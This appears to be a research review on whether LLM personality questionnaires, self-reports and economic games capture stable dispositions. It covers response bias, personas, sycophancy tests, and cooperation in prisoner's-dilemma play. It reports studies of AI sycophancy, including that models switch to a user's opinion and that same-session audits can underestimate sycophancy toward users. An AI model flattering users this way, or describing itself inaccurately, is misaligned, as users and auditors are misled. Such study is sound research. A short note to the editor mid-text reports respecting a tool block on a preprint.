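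This difference could reconcile the results. Suppose one model plays a hundred characters whose traits differ with an SD of 0.8, and it adds the same bias of 0.8 to every character's answers. Because the bias is constant, it accounts for none of the variance between characters, and the forward and reverse means have a strong negative correlation. If the bias varied between characters with an SD of 0.2, it would still account for only about 6% of the variance. But if a second model playing the same characters had a bias of −0.5, comparing the two models on forward items alone would mostly measure the difference in their biases.

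So a questionnaire can distinguish one model's characters well but different models poorly. This explanation assumes that a model's bias stays roughly constant across the characters it plays. Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was stable across parts of a questionnaire, but they didn't test personas. To test the assumption directly, researchers could have many models answer a balanced questionnaire as the same characters, then calculate the bias share between each model's characters and again between the models' averages.

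Even reliable and valid persona scores are weaker evidence about how the model behaves without a persona, and Meyer and colleagues regard that behavior as the most relevant to the model's actual use. But many products instruct the model to adopt a particular manner. For these products, a test with the same instructions is more informative than a test of the default state.

High consistency among personas may also come from stereotyped role-play. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer the 68 items of a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, using real respondents' profiles. The simulated employees' answers were too coherent, with a within-respondent SD of 0.79, against 1.19 for the real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that such coherence makes alpha and similar statistics look better than the human data justify.

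Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also fitted a statistical model to the simulated answers and used it to predict real employees' results. It explained −14% of the variance on average, which is worse than predicting the average result for every employee. The same method explained 28% when fitted to real answers. This doesn't refute Serapio-García and colleagues, because reproducing particular people from a short profile is harder than playing distinguishable characters. But a high alpha among personas is not enough to show that their answers fit together as a person's would.

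### When several traits turn out to be one

A balanced questionnaire corrects for a tendency to agree with everything, but not for a tendency to give flattering answers. A respondent who wants to look good will agree with "I am considerate" and disagree with "I am rude". The mean scores on forward and reverse items then move in opposite directions, as they would for a respondent who really is considerate. Meyer and colleagues accept that their method counts social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, as part of the trait.

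A habit of choosing extreme answers also affects the trait estimate. A model that answers 5 to forward items and 1 to reverse items gets a trait estimate of 5, while a model that answers 4 and 2 gets an estimate of 4. Both have a bias of zero, and their estimates may differ only because one model uses the ends of the scale more readily. Meyer and colleagues left this habit out of their equation to keep it simple, so the 10–19% of variance they attribute to traits is not necessarily variance in the traits the questionnaire names.

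One way to test whether consistent answers reflect the trait measured is to check whether supposedly different traits give different results. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They first compared how well the items in five questionnaires suited language models. Items adapted for models could reach an adequate standard, but the original items, written for humans, did not.

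Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so a model's score on one nearly determines its scores on the other three. Each of the four scales could have an excellent alpha and give the same scores on repeated tests, but a report that described them as four separate characteristics would be wrong, because they effectively measure the same one.

That characteristic could plausibly be social desirability. Zierahn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally had more socially desirable scores than their base versions. But a shared response bias could also make scales correlate if most of their items were keyed in the same direction, so we can't tell from the high correlations alone which explanation is correct.

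Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire does not capture meaningful differences between them. A share this small could still support a ranking, depending on the source of the other 97%. If the 3% applied to single answers and all the rest were independent error, the average of 60 answers would have a reliability of about 0.65 by the Spearman-Brown formula. That would be enough to separate models far apart in the ranking, but not neighbours. Even a stable ranking might reflect something other than the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

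### A tendency shared by 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues looked for common tendencies across a much wider range of tests. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, emotion and well-being, sending one item per request at temperature 1. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model, using weights derived from the models' own answers instead of the usual scoring key.

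They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between respondents. The first component captured 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires, including those on empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in regulating emotions, had correlations with the first component above 0.5 in absolute value.

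A general tendency to agree is unlikely to explain all of this, because it would make models that score high on the component agree more with nearly every statement, and some of the strongest item correlations were negative. Plisiecki and colleagues propose that the component partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements that attribute inner experience to it. A model that accepts such statements may agree both that it is moved by other people's troubles and that its emotions overwhelm it. It would then score high on empathy and distress, but neither score would be good evidence of the trait it is meant to measure. Agreeing with the statements also doesn't establish that the model has any such experience.

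The evidence supports this reading but is not conclusive. Statements about bodily symptoms and distress tended to have higher correlations with the component, although the analysis of wording explained only about 7% of the differences between items. Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human, which reduced disagreement between models on some items. A score that gave those items the most weight correlated at 0.864 with the component. However, the score and the component are both calculated from the same original test answers, which accounts for some of that correlation.

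For the third, psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated items for six properties. Across 289 items, those with more inner-life content had higher correlations with the component, and more socially desirable items had lower ones. When the analysis included all six properties, social desirability had a larger effect than inner-life content (−0.41 against 0.23 in standardised units). Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variance in the items' correlations.

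Scores on the component varied widely among models from the same developer. GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.52. Someone who compared either pair on an empathy questionnaire could easily mistake a difference in how the models talk about themselves for a difference in how they treat people.

### Dispositions that a comparison between models can miss

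All these percentages describe differences between models, so, like Hung's coefficients of 0, they can't show that a particular model has no disposition. A stable tendency that all 56 models shared equally would add nothing to the trait variance. The shift towards desirable answers after training suggests that models share some such tendencies.

Meyer and colleagues found that their models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale on all five dimensions, which counts against a strong trait shared across the panel. A model that ignored the content would also score near the midpoint. Individual models can still be exceptions: one with a forward mean of 4.5 and a reverse mean of 1.7 has a trait estimate of 4.4 and a bias of only 0.1, regardless of how the other 55 models score. Someone interested in a single model can calculate its two means, and needs the panel only to find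 out how unusual the result is.

Response bias is itself a disposition. Meyer and colleagues found that its direction and size were stable within models, so it can help to predict answers. For example, a model that favours the option labelled B could distort the results of software that uses it to choose between two job applicants. The bias was most stable within one questionnaire or one type of instrument and less stable between questionnaires and tasks, so it predicts answers best on similar tests. A model's tendency to choose "agree" on a rating scale is therefore weak evidence that it will favour B in a choice between applicants.

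---

This note is for the editor and should be removed before publication. I did not use the Serapio-García preprint (S1). According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked the journal page with an instruction not to look for it at another address, and the decision on the preprint is yours. I based the account of that study on your brief, the Cambridge announcement and what Meyer and Plisiecki write about it. If you clear the preprint, its method and figures can go into "The case that personality tests do work".

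## Whether stated tendencies match behaviour in a separate conversation

A questionnaire score can be useful if it predicts what a model will do, even if it doesn't reflect the trait it is named after. For example, an empathy score that partly measures how readily a model talks about feelings might still be highest in the models that give the most considerate advice. To test whether a score predicts behaviour, researchers give a model both a questionnaire and a task that requires choices, then check whether the results agree. Agreement depends heavily on whether the questionnaire is still in the model's context when the task begins.

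### Personas change the answers more than the choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. Six of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The other six were much larger and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. In separate sessions, the models also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

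- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.
- In the honesty task, the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states its confidence again on review. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two statements of confidence.
- In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it switches to the user's side.
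- In the implicit bias task, the model matches names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the link between each trait and task. For instance, people with high self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links had the expected direction, where chance would give 50%. Of the 12 models, only Qwen3 235B matched the expected directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

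The researchers then told the models to adopt an agreeable persona or a self-regulated one, and used regressions to predict from the models' scores whether the persona was in place. For the agreeable persona, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. An agreeableness score one standard deviation higher therefore multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. The persona was easy to detect from the questionnaire but almost impossible to detect from the sycophancy task.

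Han and colleagues wrote three versions of the persona, and the contrast was less sharp for some of them. The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and a coefficient of 0.32 multiplies the odds by about 1.4. For the self-regulated persona, the risk-taking coefficients ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, and none were significant.

The gap may arise partly because the questionnaire resembles the persona more closely than the behavioural test does. The researchers built the personas from words that describe the trait, and a Big Five questionnaire uses much the same words, so a model can answer it by repeating its instructions. A description of a kind and cooperative character doesn't specify whether that character should give up a moral opinion. The experiment therefore shows that a persona can change a model's self-description without changing this particular choice, but not that personas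 generally have no effect on behaviour. In the role-play study by Kovač and colleagues, for example, more benevolent characters gave a beggar somewhat more money.

### What a correlation within one model measures

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, suspected that two features of this design had affected the results. It measured broad traits, which predict particular acts only weakly even in people, and it used separate sessions, so the model had no access to its earlier answers about itself. They repeated the four tasks with 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and varied the questionnaire and whether it shared a session with the task.

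The new questionnaire drew on psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform it in that situation. Its questions cover whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it is generally cautious. They also cover the model's attitude to doing so, the outside pressure to do so and its ability to do so.

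Each questionnaire described one of two policies for the task. For sycophancy, the policies were to judge independently or to defer when uncertain, and for the card game they were to avoid losses or to seek gains. The researchers ran every model with both policies under 27 settings (three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts), which gave 54 observations per task. They scored behaviour from 0 to 1 by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire.

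Each correlation uses those 54 observations of a single model, and the main results average the correlations of the 11 models. A correlation of 0.47 for sycophancy therefore means that, within a typical model, behaviour fitted the policy better in the observations where the model endorsed it more strongly. It doesn't mean that models with a stronger intention to judge independently were less sycophantic than other models.

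Most of that variation comes from switching the policy. The observations for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias form two clusters, one per policy, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the clusters. Within a single policy, self-reports and behaviour rose and fell together only in the card game.

### With the questionnaire still in view

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same session, intention correlated with behaviour at 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. For honesty, attitude was the best predictor, at 0.67. The average over these three tasks was 0.40, which Kocielnik and colleagues compare with a correlation of about 0.47 between intention and behaviour in people. The two figures are not equivalent, because the human one describes differences between people. A closer human comparison would be to question one person 54 times, half the time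 about one policy and half about the other.

The agreement was also less fine-grained than 0.47 suggests. For each setting, the researchers calculated how much the model's intention and behaviour each changed when they switched the policy. In the card game, larger changes in intention went with larger changes in behaviour (0.46). For sycophancy, both changed with the policy on average, but the sizes of the two changes were unrelated (−0.02).

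Big Five scores predicted behaviour far less well. Their best correlations with the same three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and only three of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that broad traits don't predict behaviour at all in this design.

However, the design gives the Big Five little chance of predicting behaviour. A general questionnaire has no policies to switch between, so its correlations can only reflect differences between the 27 settings. If a model were equally agreeable and equally sycophantic in every setting, its scores would not vary and there would be nothing to correlate, however well its agreeableness explained its sycophancy. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire in a separate session, openness scores from matching settings correlated at 0.01, so the differences in openness between settings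 were almost entirely noise. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is asymmetric and reply that being specific is the advantage they wanted to test.

The study has only a little evidence on whether, for example, more agreeable models are more sycophantic, which someone choosing between products would want to know. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as human research predicts (*p* = .003), but models with higher openness were more biased, contrary to that research. The other six combinations of trait and task were not significant. With 11 models and eight combinations, one expected result is weak support for using the Big Five to choose a model.

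### When the task starts in a new session

In the second version of the experiment, the model answered the questionnaire in one session and did the task in another, with the same temperature, seed and system prompt. The table shows the link between self-report and behaviour in both versions. The last two columns show the correlation between a model's results in the shared session and its results in the separate ones.

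| Task | Link, shared session | Link, separate sessions | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link for sycophancy disappeared. The models' stated intentions stayed fairly consistent, but their behaviour changed. They almost never switched to the user's side when the questionnaire about independent judgement was in the conversation, and they switched 43% of the time when the questionnaire about deferring was there instead. In a new session with neither questionnaire, they switched 55% of the time.

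An invented model shows how this can turn a positive link into a negative one. It rates its intention to judge independently at 6 out of 7 and its intention to defer at 3, in every session:

| Policy in the questionnaire | Intention | Switches, shared session | Fit with policy | Switches, new session | Fit with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 6 | 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Defer when uncertain | 3 | 40% | 0.4 | 80% | 0.8 |

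In the shared session, the policy the model rates higher also fits its behaviour better, so the correlation is positive. In the new session, the model switches 80% of the time regardless of which questionnaire it answered elsewhere. This behaviour fits the policy it rated lower, so the correlation becomes negative. The self-report is equally stable in both cases, but it agrees with the behaviour only when both occur in the same session.

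The models weren't told to be consistent, but such agreement still doesn't require a lasting disposition, because the policy and the model's endorsement of it are still part of its input. Once a model has endorsed independent judgement, giving way to the user would be out of place in the text it is continuing, even if it gives way in most other conversations.

Even a questionnaire that mentioned no policy had an effect. With the Big Five questionnaire in context, the models switched sides 17% of the time instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. So a stated intention can't be the only cause. The design doesn't show whether the questions or the model's answers had this effect, or both. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the questions in context but replacing the answers with those of a different model.

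Kocielnik and colleagues warn that an audit that asks a model about its sycophancy and then tests it in the same session could seriously underestimate how sycophantic the model will be with its users.

#### Why honesty and implicit bias look different

The remaining correlation for honesty comes mainly from three models. In separate sessions, it was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but no higher than 0.15 for seven of the other eight. The averaging method gives extra weight to correlations near 1. If the other eight models had all been at zero, those three would still have produced an average of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary mean. The average of 0.53 is therefore good evidence about those three models, but it doesn't describe a typical model well.

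The two policies for honesty were to match confidence to accuracy and to keep confidence stable, and a model could follow both or neither. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore call the honesty result provisional, though they regard it as the clearest case of a link between stated tendency and behaviour that persists in a separate conversation.

For implicit bias, the link was negative in both versions. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. The scoring could also explain this more simply. The two policies were to categorise without bias and to categorise quickly and intuitively. If a model states a preference for the first policy but gives stereotyped answers under both, its behaviour will always match the second, and the correlation will be negative even without any effort to suppress bias. The researchers' figures are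 consistent with this explanation, because the questionnaires changed the models' self-reports far more than their bias scores.

#### Why only two models kept a positive link

Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had a link between stated tendencies and behaviour that was clearly above zero in separate sessions. Haiku's link fell slightly, from 0.75 in the shared session to 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B's link, one of the strongest in the shared session, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

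The link stays positive only if, on most of the tasks, a model's behaviour with no questionnaire in view fits the policies it endorses. Qwen3 235B met this condition on honesty. On sycophancy, its behaviour in the two versions was almost exactly opposed (−0.96), and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed nearly the same reversal. These models had mostly been following the questionnaire. Llama's result shows that having a questionnaire in view doesn't always bring a model's words and behaviour closer together. The study doesn't establish what makes Haiku and Llama different, and two models are too few to attribute the difference to their developers' training.

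### What the consistency of behaviour does and doesn't measure

Each figure in the last column of the table compares behaviour after a questionnaire with behaviour in a new session. Kocielnik and colleagues don't report a comparison of two new sessions, so the figures are not test-retest reliabilities and don't show that implicit bias is almost perfectly stable or that sycophancy is completely unstable. The invented model above switches sides in 80% of new sessions every time it is tested, yet it would have a negative consistency in this column. The −0.02 for sycophancy shows that a questionnaire in view changes sycophantic behaviour, but it doesn't show how stable that behaviour is without one.

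If the researchers calculated the 0.98 consistency from the same policy scores, as such extreme values suggest, a model would come close to 1 merely by giving stereotyped answers in both versions. The models' bias was still stable, since it hardly changed when the questionnaire was removed from view, but this doesn't mean that small differences between settings were reproducible.

For the card game, the low consistencies limit how strong an observed correlation between intention and risk-taking can be expected. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Treating 0.23 and 0.41 as rough reliabilities gives a limit of √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.12 may therefore understate how closely intention and risk-taking are related, though even 0.31 would be a weak basis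 for prediction.

Giving the models a persona did not fix the weak link between their self-reports and their behaviour in separate sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions in place of the 27 settings. Self-reports became more consistent between sessions, and for openness the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.61. The link with behaviour rose only slightly for sycophancy (from −0.07 to 0.09) and fell for honesty (from 0.53 to 0.38). None of the nine models without a positive link gained one. A company that gives its assistant a character can therefore expect the assistant to describe that character more consistently, but it has to test the behaviour separately.

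### Self-ratings compared with advice

These experiments mostly compare a model with itself, but *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) also compares models with each other. The researchers, mostly at Google, tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

The researchers rewrote 155 statements from human questionnaires as tendencies in giving advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a tendency to recommend that people who are upset with someone put themselves in that person's shoes. For each statement, a model wrote 16 situations in which a user asks what to do, each with one option that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked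 their savings. Three people reviewed every situation, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted.

The models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. Separately, they gave advice on each situation 20 times in their own words, and another model recorded which option they recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the self-ratings with this advice only for situations where fewer than 70% of people preferred the same option, because a model may have a good reason to depart from its general tendency when nearly everyone agrees.

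Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice than other models did. All 25 models also rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the comparison between models, because the percentage depends on how tempting the situations make the impulsive option, and a rating of 4 doesn't necessarily correspond to a rate of 50%.

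Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked whether each model gave more advice in line with the statements it had endorsed more strongly. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative.

Even where people were evenly divided, a model's 20 answers to one situation agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average, so random variation in the advice can't explain these results. The models had stable tendencies in these situations that their self-ratings didn't predict.

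This stability was observed under instructions that limited the models to two sentences and required them to choose one option. Without these instructions, the models usually said that both were possible. The results therefore apply to a user who insists on a clear answer. Self-ratings may be better or worse at predicting the longer, more hedged advice that models give by default.

### Forecasts of role-played choices

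A model can try to predict its own choices instead of rating a trait. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the trust game. The first player has $10 and decides how much to send to the second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played the first player.

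Each model first estimated how much people would send depending on characteristics such as age or level of education. It then played the game as 50 invented characters. The researchers correlated each model's predicted order with the order in its role-play. Across nine characteristics, the median correlation was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and 0 for the smaller one. All three models predicted the right order for openness, but their correlations for education were negative.

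These medians are rough because some characteristics have very few levels, and one with only two, such as US citizenship, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. The medians also concern beliefs about characters, so a model could predict its role-play perfectly without knowing anything about how it behaves as an assistant.

The researchers then put each model's stated beliefs into the instructions for the role-play, which is similar to leaving a questionnaire in the conversation. Agreement, measured on a slightly different set of predictions, rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma. When the researchers slightly altered the beliefs before inserting them, agreement between the altered beliefs and the role-play was low in all three models (0.30 at most). Text in the conversation can therefore bring behaviour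 into line with a statement, as it did for sycophancy, but these models did not always act as the text described.

In a second experiment, the models predicted how much they would send in each of six rounds to a partner that always returned the same amount when it could. The predictions became less accurate in later rounds for most combinations of model and partner, but not for the smaller Llama with two of the three partners. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length, which they did not test, might be more consistent.

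### Whether people would do any better

Defenders of personality tests can point out that broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual correlation at no more than about 0.20, at the low end of the range Mischel reported in 1968. Expecting a model's agreeableness score to predict its response to a single moral dilemma therefore sets a higher standard than psychologists apply to people.

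The defence partly answers Han and colleagues, because a weak link is hard to detect in a small sample. With 27 observations of one model, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant, so a test would usually miss a correlation of the size found in humans. Even if such a link existed, we would expect most of the 12 models, tested separately, not to show it. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.20 across models would require nearly 200 models, preferably not closely related ones.

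This objection has less force against Taubenfeld and colleagues, who averaged each model's advice over many situations. An average is easier to predict than a single act, as Epstein argued about people. If a trait correlates at 0.20 with behaviour in one situation, and behaviour in any two situations also correlates at 0.20, the trait should correlate at about 0.44 with average behaviour over a hundred situations. A study of 25 models would detect a link of that size about 60% of the time for any one trait. No such link appeared, which is moderate evidence that these self-ratings predict advice less well than human traits predict human behaviour, though a weaker link could still exist.

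The defence doesn't apply to the sycophancy result. The questions in that test named the task and the policy, as psychologists recommend when broad traits predict behaviour poorly, but the models' stated intentions still had no positive link with what they did in a new session.

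## Consistency in economic games

Economic games let researchers record a model's choices instead of relying on its description of itself. These choices can still vary across runs of the same game, rounds, different games and model versions. A model can be consistent at one of these levels but not at another.

### Repeated runs and reworded instructions

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B make each of five decisions 100 times. The decisions came from four games:

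- In the dictator game, one player divides $100 with another player, who has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the division, and then neither gets anything. The models made an offer in one role and stated the smallest offer they would accept in the other.
- In the public goods game, each player decides how much of $20 to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally.
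- In the bomb risk game, the player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns money, but one contains a bomb that wipes out the earnings.

The researchers divided the standard deviation (SD) of each decision by the range of possible choices and averaged the results. The average spread was 0.030 for DeepSeek, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.110 for Qwen and 0.218 for Llama. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is an SD of about 3 points for DeepSeek and 22 for Llama. GPT-4o consistently gave away $50 as dictator and was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs of the ultimatum game.

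The spread of 0.231 for people was measured across different people who each decided once, so Llama alone varied almost as much as a group of people. The comparison between models isn't entirely fair either, because each ran at its default temperature, 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek.

Models that answered consistently in one format did not always give the same answers in another. When the researchers offered a list of 21 options instead of asking for a number, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. Some of these changes may be too small to matter. If a model gives away exactly $50 in all 100 runs of one format, giving $45 in five runs of the other is enough for a significant difference, although the average moves by only 25 cents. In the ultimatum game, the options went up in steps of $5, so GPT-4o could not give its usual answer of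 $1.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model's choices were consistent with each other. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The exchange rate between points and money differed between the accounts and changed every round. The choices scored 1 if a single set of preferences could explain all of them, and less if they contradicted each other. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored 1.000, Qwen 0.980 and Llama 0.953. Putting all 25 questions into one prompt lowered Qwen's score to 0.739 and Llama's to 0.841, but barely changed the scores of the two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

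A model could get a perfect score while ignoring the exchange rates, though. If it answered "50 points each" every time, it would score 1, because some people's preferences would lead them to spend equal amounts on both accounts at any exchange rate.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, mostly small or older ones, on ten neutral wordings of the dictator game, running each wording ten times per model. It then varied the system prompt, the amount and the currency. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to an equal split. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and, to some extent, Mixtral were much more erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the instructions said "BTC" than when they said "Bitcoin", which is the same currency.

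Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference to most models, while the longer prompts from DeepSeek's and Grok's chat products made several models more generous. The results for Llama are unclear because Einwiller and colleagues list it both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed.

The recording method may exaggerate the difference between steady and erratic models. Each model wrote a free answer and then converted it into amounts kept and given. If a model swaps the two amounts, a 70/30 split becomes 30/70 but a 50/50 split stays the same, so this error would rarely affect models that usually split equally. The published plots also combine the ten wordings with the ten repeats. Further analysis of the same data could separate the effect of wording on Gemini's answers from chance variation, as Haase and colleagues' study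 of creative prompts did.

### Whether an agent keeps its policy between rounds

In a repeated game, a model can also change its behaviour from one round to the next. Two studies from Northeastern University examined this with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Granite, Falcon and Qwen families. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing the number in advance. The instructions described the game neutrally or set it in the context of business, the environment, social life, teamwork or international relations. In half the games, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every choice. Game theorists call such messages "cheap talk" because they are not binding and do not directly affect the payoffs.

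Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, measured how steadily a group of agents cooperated over ten rounds. They fitted a smooth curve to the share of agents that cooperated in each round and measured how far the shares strayed from it. For Qwen with neutral instructions, the typical distance was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 when agents could not exchange messages and 0.06 when they could. Messages made the group significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and instructions.

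This measure can miss unsteady agents entirely, because their changes may cancel out:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the agents | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| The other half | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Share that cooperates | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The group looks perfectly steady, even though every agent changes its move every round. The second study, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), therefore counted how often each agent changed its move from one round to the next.

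The results for Falcon and Gemma suggest that the problem is real. In the first study, when agents played without messages, both models' group averages differed from the smooth curve by only 1 to 10 percentage points, and Lorè and Heydari described both models as stable. In the second study, when agents played the prisoner's dilemma without messages, Falcon agents changed their move 52% of the time and Gemma agents 44%, compared with 50% for an agent that chose each move by coin toss.

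Lorè and colleagues ran 19,200 games, adding three games to the prisoner's dilemma. In Snowdrift, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator but by cooperating against a defector. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by matching the other's move, and both earn most if they cooperate. In Harmony, cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. Across all four games, agents changed their move 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

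An agent that cooperates at random with the same probability *p* in every round changes its move at most half the time, because the probability of a change is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Without messages, Qwen agents changed their moves 94% of the time and Granite agents 92%, so they must have been alternating. They did so even in Harmony, where defecting always earns fewer points than cooperating.

Reciprocity doesn't explain this pattern, although some changes of move are sensible responses to the other player. In most of the alternating pairs, both players cooperated in one round and both defected in the next. Two players who started with the same move and then copied each other's last move would never change. The researchers suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their most recent action, and note that testing this would require presenting the earlier rounds differently.

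Lorè and Heydari's results at temperature 0 show that repeated runs reveal little about how steadily an agent plays from round to round. Without messages, the distance from the smooth curve was 0.52 for Granite in all six settings and for Qwen in five, about what one would expect if all the agents switched moves in step. The 100 games in each setting were almost certainly identical, so rerunning them would give perfect test-retest reliability even though the agents' moves were as unsteady as possible. The alternation is also easy to predict once noticed, so these agents did have a stable disposition, though not one to cooperate or to defect.

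#### Changed policy or chance

An agent can change its move because its policy has changed or because it drew a different action from the same policy. Lorè and colleagues separated the two by reading the models' probabilities directly. If an agent cooperates with probability *p* in one round and *q* in the next, the chance of a change is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

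The first term after the equals sign measures the change in policy, and the other two measure the randomness of each choice. If both probabilities are 0.5, the chance that the choice changes is 0.5, all from randomness. If the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9, that chance is 0.82, and the change in policy contributes 0.64 of it.

The researchers then replayed finished games, keeping the history fixed and changing only the current message. For Qwen, the partner's message lowered the expected rate of change by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Of this, 4.2 points came from a steadier policy and 8.7 from less random choices. Irrelevant text in the same place lowered the rate by 7.4 points, so the content of the message explains only part of the effect. For Granite, the partner's current message had no clear effect, although messages had reduced changes by 73.5 points in the full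 games. Granite's steadiness in those games probably depended on earlier messages, its own messages or the history those messages had produced.

A policy that holds only while such text is in context resembles the stated intentions that Kocielnik and colleagues left in the conversation before testing for sycophancy. The messages also raised cooperation by 18 to 23 points, depending on the game, so communication changed what agents chose as well as how consistently they chose it.

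Messages significantly reduced changes in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and instructions, but increased them in five, all with social or teamwork instructions. Lorè and Heydari found another exception when they placed 50 agents in a network and let each send one message to all its neighbours. Full sentences steadied the group or made no clear difference, but one-word messages made Qwen and Gemma groups more erratic in randomly connected networks. These results are group averages, so they don't show whether individual agents also became more erratic.

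### Cooperation across 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, for a total of 826,990 decisions. The models had no system prompt and ran at temperature 1. The options were labeled with randomly assigned letters so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for a preference for cooperation. Unlike the agents in the Northeastern studies, the models were told how many rounds they would play.

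A model's cooperation rate is an average over ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. In one of the other three, players take from a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. In another, they choose cheap or expensive dishes before splitting the bill, and in the last, they decide whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only if it isn't crowded.

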